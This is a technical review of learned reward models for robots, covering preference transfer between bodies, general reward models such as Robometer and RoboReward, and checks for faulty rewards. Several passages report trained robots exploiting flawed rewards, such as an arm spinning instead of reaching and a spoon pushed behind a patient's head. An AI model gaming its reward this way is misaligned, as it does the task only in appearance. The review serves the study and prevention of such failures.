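Mattson and colleagues' plots suggest that something similar happened. On a failed attempt, the reward that XIRL learned from mixed videos rose sharply towards the end, while most of the other rewards stayed low and nearly constant. The alignment had probably matched the final frames of failed videos with those of successful ones. The robot could then earn a high reward when the scene looked like the end of a video, even if it had not moved a block.

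X-RLHF shows a milder form of the same gap. It had the highest tau, but its reward jumped when a block entered the zone and gave little guidance between those jumps. Its robots learned to push in as many blocks as they could in one go, but had little incentive to fetch the rest. The reward XIRL learned from successful videos, by contrast, kept rising even while the robot moved away from the zone to collect more blocks.

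### Copying one leg to make two

A designer who knows how two robots' bodies correspond can translate the recordings by hand. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) did this in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* for a simulated one-legged hopper and two-legged walker. Their method, SARA, was designed mainly to tolerate wrong labels.

SARA splits the labelled pairs into a set of preferred recordings and a set of rejected ones, and ignores which recording was paired with which. One network converts each recording into a list of numbers, and a second network combines many recordings into a single list. During training, SARA divides each set at random into two halves. It pulls the lists for the two preferred halves together and pushes them away from the lists for the rejected halves. Afterwards, the whole preferred set gives one fixed list, z*. The reward at time t is

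r(t) = cos(z(t), z*),

where z(t) represents the robot's attempt up to that moment. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A few wrong labels have little effect on a list that summarises hundreds of recordings. On one set of hopper recordings labelled by people, SARA scored 84.7, and it scored 82.9 after Rajaram and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels. Preference Transformer, which uses the Bradley–Terry model, fell from 74.5 to 49.8. SARA did better than Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 combinations of task and error rate, but the older methods sometimes scored higher when the labels were correct and there were many expert recordings.

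To transfer the hopper's preferences, Rajaram and colleagues rewrote its recordings in the walker's format:

| Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|
| Height and tilt of the torso | The same |
| Speeds of the torso | The same |
| Angles of the thigh, leg and foot joints | Copied to both legs |
| Speeds of those joints | Copied to both legs |
| Motor torques | Copied to both legs |

This turns the 11 numbers that describe the hopper's state into 17, and its three actions into six. SARA learned from the 500 rewritten pairs, scored existing recordings of the walker, and trained a policy on the scored recordings by offline reinforcement learning. The walker scored only a few points below the 78.2 it reached with preferences about its own recordings. Training with the true reward gave 77.5.

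Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is physically unrealistic, because a good walker doesn't move its legs in unison. The transfer may have worked because the torso matters most. Both robots should stay upright and move forwards, and the numbers that describe this needed no translation. Offline training may also have limited the harm from a reward that favours hopping on both legs. A test with a reward of zero would show how much the hopper's preferences contributed. The mapping depends on the close resemblance between the two bodies, so the same method couldn't copy a stick's movements to a gripper's fingers.

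### Tests on physical robots

The strongest recent hardware evidence comes from videos of people. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, train a network on household videos to predict how points on an object will move from one frame to the next. The reward compares each predicted movement p with the observed movement q:

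reward = Σ max(cos(p, q), 0),

where the sum runs over the tracked points. If a point on a microwave door should move by (3, 4) and moves by (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96. A movement in the opposite direction earns nothing, and neither does a door that stays still. The reward ignores the robot's arm, so it doesn't matter that the videos show a human one.

Verghese and Atkeson compared this with VIP, an earlier reward that, like XIRL's, measures how far an image is from the goal in a learned feature space. A Franka arm started from a policy trained on ten demonstrations and practised for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The table gives the average success rate over three training runs, with 20 trials after each.

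| Reward | Open a microwave | Fold a cloth | Wipe a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 45.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Distance to the goal (VIP) | 23.3% | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Movement of the object | 76.7% | 73.3% | 56.7% |

Practising with VIP's goal-distance reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one cloth-folding run, the arm learned to skip the grasp, move straight to where the fold should end, and stop there. When the robot missed the microwave handle and pulled back anyway, VIP gave it some reward, while the reward based on the object's movement gave it none. These failures resemble XIRL's collapse on mixed videos, although here the human videos mostly showed successes. Training a reward only on successes may not require it to distinguish a finished task from a robot in the right position. VIP was at some disadvantage because it is a general model that takes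 an image of the goal, while Verghese and Atkeson trained their network separately for each task.

Other work also computes the reward from the object rather than the demonstrator's body. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) bases the reward on an object's path in a single human demonstration, trains a policy in simulation and tests it on a real robot. *GenFlowRL* (2025) checks an object-based reward on a real arm for four tasks, including pouring and folding, with five human demonstrations each. The reward rose steadily as the arm followed the expert's motions, but those motions were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show whether a robot could learn from the reward.

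*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) instead starts from expert videos of a simulated robot. It translates camera images of the real robot into the style of the simulation before scoring them. The scores correlated well with the true reward on random attempts by the real robot, but again no policy was trained on that robot.

No published study appears to have repeated Mattson and colleagues' comparison on physical robots, so the evidence on learning rewards from demonstrations that vary in both body and quality still comes mainly from two-dimensional block-pushing. Researchers have studied parts of the problem separately. Wang and colleagues transferred preferences between different arms in simulation, with a loss of 5 to 15 percentage points. *X-Diffusion* (2025) treats human movements that a robot can't physically follow as low-quality data,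 and *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) pools often poor recordings from many robots, but both train policies rather than transferable rewards. *Robometer* comes closest to what is needed, given Mattson and colleagues' results, since it learns one reward from many robots and can recognise failed attempts by a drop or stall in predicted progress.

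## General reward models trained on many robots

A general reward model is a single network that scores many tasks on many robots. It takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and returns a reward. A laboratory can use it unchanged on a new task, without collecting new preference labels or matching the task to an earlier one. The instruction specifies the goal, which transferred labels can't do by themselves.

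Such a model needs far more training examples than people could compare. Its developers therefore write programs that produce labels from existing recordings.

### Labels from elapsed time

In a successful demonstration, the robot is probably about halfway to its goal when half the time has passed. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, use this to train a reward model. For frame t of a video with T frames, the model should predict t/T. If the video doesn't match the instruction, it should predict zero. The loss is

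loss = Σ (R(t) − t/T)² + Σ R′(t)²,

where R is the score for a matching video and R′ the score for an unrelated one.

Successful demonstrations contain few setbacks, so ReWiND creates some by playing part of a video backwards. For example, if a hand reaches for a cup in a 10-frame video and grasps it at frame 6, ReWiND might play frames 1 to 6, then 5, 4 and 3. The targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 as the hand reaches and grasps, then fall to 0.3 as it appears to drop the cup.

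ReWiND needs about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own surroundings, plus about 356,000 public recordings. For a new task it needs only an instruction, although in the experiments a person also signalled when the robot had succeeded. It did twice as well as other methods in simulation and improved a real two-armed robot's starting policies fivefold.

### Labels from changed instructions

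Another way to turn a success into a failure is to keep the video and change the instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts a pepper in a pot. The same video would show partial progress if the instruction had been to put the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it had been to clean the pot.

Language models write the new instructions, and a vision-language model rejects those that don't fit the video. The program also cuts successful videos short. Each example's final state gets a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). The training set has about 45,000 examples, including real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people tested robot policies and scored the results.

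Training on the altered examples cut the smaller RoboReward model's average error from 1.45 points to 0.85 on a benchmark of 2,831 examples that people had checked. With the changed instructions but not the shortened videos, the error was 1.08. The larger model had an error of 0.67, the lowest of 22 models. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, had an error of 0.91. These competing models date from 2025, so newer general-purpose models may do better.

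Lee and colleagues then trained a real WidowX arm on two tasks with different sources of reward, and ran 20 trials of each resulting policy:

| Source of reward | Moves a toy monkey onto a towel | Opens a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person who marked successes | 75% | 90% |

### Comparisons that no person made

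Elapsed time is a poor label for a failed attempt. A robot may reach the cup, drop it, pick it up again and run out of time, and it is unclear what progress score each frame deserves. It is much easier to label the whole attempt as worse than a success. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues built *Robometer* on this observation. A program makes three kinds of comparison:

1. **Success against failure.** Both videos have the same instruction, and the program prefers the expert demonstration to the failed attempt. If both have partial scores, it prefers the higher one.
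2. **Right against wrong task.** The program takes videos of two different tasks and picks one of their instructions. It prefers the video that matches and gives the other a progress target of zero throughout.
3. **Forward against rewound.** The program prefers an ordinary stretch of a demonstration to a version that runs partly or wholly backwards.

The model receives eight frames from each video, whatever its original length, so it can't use length as a sign of quality.

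Robometer's labels still depend on people, although nobody compared pairs of videos for it. Operators gave the demonstrations, and RoboArena's evaluators provided partial scores. Many recordings continue after the task is done, so Liang and colleagues spent about two minutes per source watching ten videos to find where the task usually ended.

### The million recordings

Robometer's training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 entries and covers 21 embodiments. The dataset's table groups them as follows:

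| Type of source | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly expert demonstrations | 846,139 | 80% |
| Mixed-quality robot data | 140,299 | 13% |
| People only | 37,030 | 3% |
| People and robots doing the same tasks | 35,902 | 3% |

Each entry pairs a video with an instruction, so one recording can produce several entries. One humanoid dataset supplies 216,911 entries from 34,098 long recordings, because each step of a task also counts as a task.

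Nearly three quarters of the mixed-quality entries come from simulators. Only about 38,000 entries, less than 4% of the whole set, come from mixed-quality collections recorded on physical robots. Some of those had unreliable labels. In one collection, where a vision-language model had judged success, a filter removed 45% of the recordings.

### Three losses

Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model with about 4 billion weights. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

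loss = L(progress) + L(preference) + L(success).

The progress target at frame t is again t/T, but the model predicts a probability for each of ten levels instead of a single number. For example, the third of eight frames has a target of 3/8, or 0.375. If the nearest levels are 0.35 and 0.45, the target puts 75% on the first and 25% on the second, which gives a weighted average of 0.375. Failed attempts generally have no progress targets.

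The model predicts preference by taking both videos and outputting the probability that the program labeled the first as better, with the usual cross-entropy loss. The target for success is 0 until the task is complete and 1 from then on.

Robometer has separate outputs for preference and progress, and the progress output serves as the reward. Comparisons affect the reward only by changing the weights that the two outputs share, whereas in the Bradley–Terry approach they determine it directly. Liang and colleagues also tried a Bradley–Terry loss, which scores each video separately, but it ranked new recordings much less well (Kendall's tau was 0.33, versus 0.64 for the standard version). They think the model benefits from processing both videos together.

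### What the comparisons add

To measure how much each part of Robometer contributes, Liang and colleagues collected recordings at three institutions, in scenes absent from the training data and partly with new robots. Their table lists 571 recordings, but their text gives 976. They tested how well each version's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task.

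| Training | Kendall's tau | Average score gap between success and failure | Correlation with time in successful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons, but no recorded failures | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.31 means 66% of pairs are in the right order, 0.54 means 77%, and 0.64 means 82%. The last column hardly changes, because all three versions give rising scores to successful videos. The comparisons mainly improve the scoring of unsuccessful videos.

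Here, artificial comparisons added 0.23 to tau and recorded failures another 0.10. In a separate test on LIBERO, a collection of simulated arm tasks, the failures mattered more. Tau rose from 0.63 to 0.74 with comparisons and to 0.92 with failures. But the training and test failures both came from adding random noise to demonstrations, which probably made the test failures easier to recognise.

Of the three kinds of comparison, rewound videos contributed most on the new scenes. Without them, tau fell to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without wrong-task pairs and 0.59 without pairs of different quality. The pretrained vision-language model was also essential. An enlarged version of ReWiND's network, trained on the same million entries, scored a tau of 0.01, no better than guessing. ReWiND was designed for small datasets that include the robot's own surroundings, so this result doesn't contradict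 its original ones.

RoboReward's smaller model scored 0.50 on the same recordings. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when trained on its own, so about a third of its advantage comes from the method and two thirds from the data.

### Trials on real robots

Liang and colleagues next used Robometer to train a Franka arm on a cluttered table. Training started from π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, which moved a bowl from a dish rack to the table in 20% of trials. Robometer supplied the reward and determined when an attempt had succeeded, while a person only reset the scene. After about 40 minutes of practice, the success rate was 85%, compared with 55% when RoboReward's smaller model replaced Robometer.

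False successes explain much of the difference. During training, RoboReward's scores counted 51 attempts as successes, but 45 of them had failed, often because the robot had picked up the wrong object. Robometer's scores counted 18 successes, all correctly. The errors mattered because each step before success carried a one-point penalty, which a false success ended early.

In a two-stage task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. A vision-language model divided the task into stages, and Robometer determined when to move from the first to the second. The success rate rose from 20% to 70%. With RoboReward it stayed at 20%, because RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the corn landed near the pot, and the robot moved on to the lid.

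Liang and colleagues also tested offline reinforcement learning on an SO-101, an arm absent from Robometer's training data. For putting bread in an oven, they had 30 successful and 45 failed recordings. For putting a bowl on a plate, they had 20 successes and 15 failures, plus the same numbers for each of two other tasks in the scene. Policies trained with Robometer's scores succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative, which was either RoboReward or a reward given only at the end. This test is the closest to what a laboratory with a new arm and uneven recordings would face, though it still required successful recordings on that arm.

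The same scores can select training data. From 50 recordings of a two-armed robot doing various tasks, Robometer picked the 100 segments most relevant to an instruction. In tests of stirring a pot and opening a drawer, policies trained on these segments succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative selection.

### How much 20 trials can show

Each success rate in these experiments comes from 20 trials, so 85% means 17 successes and 55% means 11. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying success rates that fit such a result. With n trials and an observed rate p, the range is

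[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Observed rate | Range with 20 trials | Range with 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Robometer) | 64% to 95% | 77% to 91% |
| 55% (RoboReward) | 34% to 74% | 45% to 64% |

On the bowl task, the two trained robots' ranges for 20 trials overlap. If the robots were equally good, a gap of six or more successes in either direction would occur about 8% of the time, so Robometer's advantage is likely but not certain. On the two-stage task, 14 successes against 4 would be very unlikely by chance. The improvement over the starting policy is clear in both tasks, since a 20% success rate has a range of only 8% to 42%.

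The same caution applies to RoboReward's own trials. On the toy monkey task, the policy trained with a person's reward succeeded 15 times and the one trained with RoboReward 10 times. Two equally good policies would show a gap that large about 19% of the time, so the trials can't show whether RoboReward is nearly as good as a person or much worse.

These calculations account only for chance variation between trials. A second training run with the same reward could also produce a robot that performs better or worse, and more trials of the first robot wouldn't measure that difference.

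### When scores and comparisons disagree

*SPUR* (2025) combined progress with artificial comparisons before Robometer did. It trained a vision-language model on progress, wrong-task pairs and rewound videos. Each part improved the reward on new tasks in LIBERO and Meta-World, though both are simulations.

Scores and comparisons can contradict each other. A vision-language model may give attempt A a 4 and attempt B a 3, yet prefer B when it compares the two. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found such reversals in 20% of the pairs in its automatically labelled training data. Its method treats the comparisons as correct and changes the scores as little as possible to remove the conflict.

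Suppose attempts A, B and C have scores of 2, 4 and 3, but the comparisons rank C above B and B above A. The method replaces the scores of B and C with their average, 3.5, and rounds both up to 4. The new scores of 2, 4 and 4 don't reverse any comparison, but B and C are now tied. If the comparisons are right, the scores before rounding are provably closer to the true ones than the original scores were.

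TrustRoboReward's smaller model judged 83% of comparisons between attempts correctly, while RoboReward's model of the same size judged 58% correctly, but RoboReward had never trained on comparisons. When scoring single attempts, TrustRoboReward's smaller model got 76.0 points out of 100 and RoboReward's got 74.1. Among the larger models, RoboReward was ahead by 78.0 to 75.6. Most of the overall improvement came from adding new types of training data rather than from correcting the score labels. RoboReward got 67.8 overall, compared with 77.1 for TrustRoboReward with uncorrected labels and 78.0 for the full method.

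Wang and colleagues used the rewards to improve programs that generate videos of robots doing tasks. They did not report training a physical robot. Three annotators compared the results, and TrustRoboReward won about 69% of 68 comparisons with RoboReward, with an uncertainty range of 57% to 79%.

The table compares the five models by what they learn from and their main result when used to train a policy.

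| Model | Training signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Elapsed time, wrong instructions, rewound videos | Twice the performance of other methods in simulation, five times that of the starting policy on a real robot |
| RoboReward | Scores from 1 to 5 for real, relabelled and shortened videos | 5% to 50% and 10% to 80% on a real arm |
| SPUR | Progress and artificial comparisons | Better reward scores in simulation, but no policy result reported in its summary |
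| Robometer | Progress, success, artificial comparisons and recorded failures | 20% to 85% and 20% to 70% on a real arm |
| TrustRoboReward | Scores and comparisons from another AI model, corrected to agree | 69% of comparisons won on generated video |

### Newer models and outside tests

Elapsed time can be a misleading measure of progress even in a successful video. Suppose two operators each take 8 seconds to open a drawer, but one grasps the handle after 2 seconds and the other hesitates and grasps it after 6. The first grasp gets a progress target of 0.25 and the second 0.75, although the drawer is still closed in both. *Yuheng* (2026) addresses this by tying progress to reference images of the task's stages. *RoboStep* (2026) also tracks progress step by step. *Dream2Reward* (2026) takes a different approach from Robometer and learns from successful demonstrations.

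Outside groups have rarely tested these models. Chen and colleagues found ReWiND less accurate than their own model at sorting shirt-folding attempts. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) used Robometer as an upper bound for its own reward, which shows confidence in Robometer but doesn't test its accuracy.

Models also tend to do better on their own developers' benchmarks. On RoboReward's benchmark, the larger RoboReward model had an error of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for a version of Robometer trained on the same data. On Robometer's test recordings, the order was reversed. That Robometer version was half the size of the larger RoboReward model and beat the smaller one, so size may explain part of the difference. A laboratory still can't assume that the best model on either benchmark will be the best for its own robot.

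### What these comparisons leave out

Suppose a person wants a robot to hold a bag of chips by its edges to avoid crushing the chips. Two expert recordings show the bag reaching the plate, but in one the gripper squeezes the middle of the bag. Robometer's program ranks both recordings above a failed attempt, a video of another task and their own rewound versions. It has no basis for ranking one above the other, and both have a final progress target of 1. A million more recordings with the same kinds of labels wouldn't change this.

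The instruction could mention the edges. In a coffee-making example, Robometer's score rose more steadily when the instruction described the steps in detail. But probably few of Robometer's wrong-task pairs differ only in how the robot did the same thing. One source covers details of motion, such as stirring exactly three times, but it supplies only 83 of the million entries. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that language can leave a task's physical details underspecified.

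RoboReward comes closer, since it gives a 4 to a result that misses one minor requirement. But it scores only the final state, so it wouldn't penalise a robot that spun the bag around on the way. FLORA, a larger model described in *Yuheng* (and unrelated to the FLoRA fine-tuning method), can score behaviour against a written list of criteria, which could help people who can put their preference into words.

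Some preferences also depend on things a camera doesn't show. Robometer doesn't directly measure contact force or how secure a grasp is, so it can't penalise a grip that is too tight until the damage is visible. It also hasn't learned to recognise dangerous situations. Liang and colleagues suggest training a separate output for safety.

### Adding a few human preferences

General reward models adapt well to new data. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 robot successes, failures and corrections. Low-rank adaptation raised Kendall's tau from 0.44 to 0.79. The original vision-language model reached only 0.07 with the same training, so Robometer's earlier training made a large difference. But RoboFAC's labels record whether the robot succeeded, not what a person prefers, and one person would compare far fewer than 11,000 recordings.

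There seems to be no published test of Robometer with 20 or 100 human preferences about how to do a task. The nearest evidence comes from other models. RAPL changed how a robot held a cup or a bag with 20 human rankings, and CLIFT calibrated its reward model with 100 comparisons. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh and colleagues had a vision-language model label most pairs and people label the uncertain ones. This division of labeling would not help with the chips, because the model may be confident that both attempts are equally good, or that the wrong one is better.

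Fine-tuning Robometer's preference output on a few human comparisons might not be enough, because the reward comes from a separate output. A more direct option is to keep the progress score fixed and learn a small correction to it from the comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* does this with hand-written rewards. Suppose both ways of carrying the bag have a final score of 0.95 and a dropped bag has 0.30. A correction of at most 0.1 up or down could put the edge grip at 1.05 and the tight grip at 0.85, while the dropped bag could not rise above 0.40. The person's labels would then determine which successful attempt scores higher, without raising a failure above a success. The limit would protect against errors in the new labels, but not against large errors in Robometer's own scores.

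## Testing a learned reward

A reward model can match almost every label a person gave and still train a robot to do the wrong thing. Four checks catch different causes. Those that take the least work come first, since there is no point training a robot on a reward that fails them.

| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train with a zero or constant reward | Success on this task depends on the reward | The learned reward may be poor |
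| 2. Rank attempts the model has not seen | The model can sort attempts like these | It may rely on a false cue |
| 3. Change one suspected cue at a time | The score doesn't depend on those cues | It may depend on others |
| 4. Train a policy and measure true success | The reward worked for that training run | Another run may exploit it |

### Does the task need a reward?

To find out when offline training needs a reward, Shin and colleagues trained policies on 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, using the true rewards, zeros, or a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. They then calculated

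loss = (true − best baseline) / (true − worst baseline),

where the baselines are the zero reward, the constant reward and a policy that acts at random. A negative result counts as zero. In the small maze, for example, the loss is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 87%. Shin and colleagues kept datasets with a loss of at least 20% for testing learned rewards. The table gives some of the results.

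| Recordings | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87% |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86% |
| Merging traffic, random driving | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 58% |
| Half-cheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20% |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0% |
| Hopper, mixed quality | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

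Only the four datasets at the top of the table and one of the three kitchen datasets reached the threshold. All five hopper datasets and the other four half-cheetah datasets fell short. The mazes need a reward because their recordings show trips to many random places, and only the reward identifies the right destination.

When all the recordings come from experts, offline training can produce a good policy even if the reward is bad. The algorithm in this test imitates each recorded action with a weight of exp(A/β), where A is how much better things turned out than expected and β is a constant. If every reward is zero, A is always zero and every weight is 1. The algorithm then copies all the actions equally, which is behavioural cloning, and the resulting policy performs like the experts. Even a constant reward can carry information. If the reward is +1 per step, recordings that end early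 because the robot fell get less weight.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found the same effect with five other algorithms and about 16,000 trained policies. Some robots did well even when the rewards had the wrong sign. Many offline algorithms treat situations that the recordings don't cover as bad, so the policy learns to stay within the recordings. If the recordings stop when the robot falls, the policy has to keep the robot from falling to stay within them for long.

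Varied recordings weaken this effect, because they offer many ways to stay within the data. On the mixed-quality hopper recordings, Li and colleagues' policies generally did worse with wrong rewards, whereas Shin and colleagues' policy did slightly better with a constant reward than with the true one. A baseline result therefore applies only to one combination of recordings and algorithm, and a laboratory has to run the baseline on its own combination. Scores on such recordings, which Luu and colleagues also use in their locomotion tests, are hard to interpret without that baseline.

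Some datasets avoid the problem by design. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* introduced one such set of Meta-World recordings. According to *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), no algorithm can learn from these recordings with random or constant rewards. With an ordinary reward model trained on 500 scripted labels, the robot closed a box in only 10% of trials, compared with 52% for the ranked-list method and 93% for the true reward. But the ordinary reward model reached 98% on drawer opening, so a laboratory that tested only that task would have missed the weakness.

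If a policy trained with zero reward performs as well as one trained with the learned reward, the learned reward may still be good, but the policy's success is not evidence that it is.

### Ranking new attempts

The test should hold out whole recordings, not just pairs. Otherwise the same clip can appear in both a training pair and a test pair, and the model may have memorized it. If the reward is meant for a new task or robot, the test needs attempts from that task or robot, including failures. Fifty test pairs give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the reward orders 45 of them correctly, its underlying accuracy could be anywhere from 79% to 96%, and the range is wider if the pairs share recordings.

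An overall score can hide a serious weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested Robometer on a simulated robot that was told to open the middle of several drawers. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Wrong-drawer attempts made up 17% of the failures, and most of the others made little progress and were easy to recognise. The overall figure is the weighted average:

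0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85.

A laboratory should therefore calculate the ranking score separately for each kind of failure.

Researchers disagree about how well such scores predict the trained robot's success. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated arm tasks with RoboReward-style models saved at different stages of training. The models' accuracy on new recordings correlated strongly with the policies' success (r = 0.83). *Robometer* likewise reports that a model with better ranking scores produced better policies. But *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced robots that performed worse than those trained with other models at 98.5%.

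Two differences probably explain much of this. Lee and colleagues compared models that ranged from untrained to fully trained, while Tien and colleagues compared models that were all accurate. Lee and colleagues' robots also started from a policy learned from demonstrations, and training only steered it among actions it could already produce. Tien and colleagues' robots learned from scratch, so their behavior could differ much more from the recordings. Accuracy on new recordings is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models, but much less useful for choosing among good ones.

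### Looking for false cues

Tien and colleagues trained their reward models on 52,326 scripted comparisons per task, far more than any person could provide. The models ranked new attempts well, but the robots trained with those models did badly.

| Simulated task | Test pairs in the right order | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
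| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

More labels hardly helped. On the reaching task, success was 4% with 780 comparisons and 5% with 7,140.

The arm folded up and spun instead of reaching for the target. The reward model had learned from the recordings that faster joints went with slightly higher rewards, and a spinning arm moves so fast that this small bonus outweighs everything else. Joint speed is a distractor feature, an input that has no effect on the true reward. Success on the reaching task fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors among the inputs, and removing them all improved it greatly.

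Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the false cue came from an input that the reward needs. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon backwards, towards the face, so it gave even higher scores when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Wrong labels made such mistakes worse. Tien and colleagues simulated a person whose answers were drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made only about 3% of labels wrong in the datasets they checked. The learned rewards were at least as accurate on new pairs as those learned from perfect labels, but the robots trained on them did far worse.

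Missing information reduced performance the most. In one feeding test, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of trials when the reward model had all the relevant information, but in only 4.0% when the reward model had no information about the food. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but spilled the food on the way. With the same limited view, a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time. A reward model can therefore need more information to evaluate a task than the robot needs to perform it.

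Changing one input and recalculating the score can reveal a false cue. The score should rise as a simulated spoon approaches the mouth and fall as it moves past. Tien and colleagues calculated how the score responded to each input at each moment, and found that it kept rising as the spoon moved behind the head. For a model that reads instructions, the simplest input to change is the wording. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

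### Choosing comparisons that separate the cues

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid-world tasks with false cues. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. If the agent stops only at the goal in the recordings, calm water predicts success perfectly, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

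A recording in which the agent stops too early helps separate reaching the goal from calm water as cues. If a person ranks it below a recording that reaches the goal, calm water can't be the reason. Randomly chosen pairs may never include this comparison. IMPEC addresses this by selecting the recording whose rank would provide the most information about the reward model, then adding it to a ranked list built from pairwise comparisons.

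With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC raised the average score from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty grid and from 8.7 to 17.7 in a grid with lava, mostly because the agent pursued the false goal in fewer runs. All the methods did badly in a task where the agent had to go to a door. Each result comes from five runs, and Chen, Toyer and Shkurti describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also kept errors in the labels rare, which favours a method that relies on a ranked list. If no recording separates the cues, IMPEC can't help until somebody makes one that does.

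### How 95% accuracy can produce a bad policy

Suppose there are 40 recordings of a feeding robot. In 39 of them, the spoon stops 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 39 cm in front of the mouth. In the last, it swings past and stops 40 cm behind the mouth. A person always prefers the spoon to be closer. The reward model has learned to score

reward = −x,

where x is the position in centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it.

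The model correctly orders all 741 pairs formed by the 39 recordings in front. The other 39 pairs each include the remaining recording, which should rank lowest but scores +40, so the model gets them all wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 741 of 780, or 95%. Stopping at the mouth scores 0, so a robot that practises with this reward will move the spoon as far behind the head as it can. If its arm reaches 80 cm, it earns 80 points. No recording shows a spoon there, so nobody could have marked that position as bad.

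Because training favours whatever scores highest, the robot does a behaviour more and more if the reward model overrates it, whereas it gives up an underrated behaviour with little harm. Labels keep errors small near the recorded behaviour, but nothing limits them elsewhere. Watching the few highest-scoring recordings is a quick way to look for overrated behaviour, and in this example the top one is the worst of all.

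Where the errors lie also affects more elaborate measures. Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent. On recordings like the training data, a reward learned from partly wrong labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the behaviour of trained robots (0.164 against 0.130).

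### Comparing the learned reward with true success

After training a policy, a laboratory should measure the policy's success without using the reward model, by having people judge a sample of attempts or by using sensors. If success is low, the laboratory should then use the learned reward to score the trained robot and a known good one.

On the reaching task, the learned reward gave the spinning arm 45.0 points and an arm trained on the true reward 3.4. Training had worked, but the learned reward scored the wrong arm higher. On the half-cheetah, with the most labels, the learned reward gave the robot trained on it 191 points and a better robot 816. The reward ranked the two robots correctly, but training had failed to find the better behaviour. More labels might help on the reaching task but probably not on the half-cheetah.

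Collecting labels on the robot's new behaviour is the usual remedy for a faulty reward, but it doesn't always work. Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the latest attempts for 50 rounds, and success stayed low. A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour made things worse, because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), an agent in a grid was supposed to visit every square that contained tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, it had learned to stay on one of those squares.

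A robot can succeed even if its learned reward is flawed, because a reward model trained together with a policy only has to be right about the behaviour that policy tried. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that such a reward can fail to train a new policy from scratch. Anyone who plans to reuse a reward should therefore freeze it and train at least one new policy on it.

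### Reward hacking on a real robot

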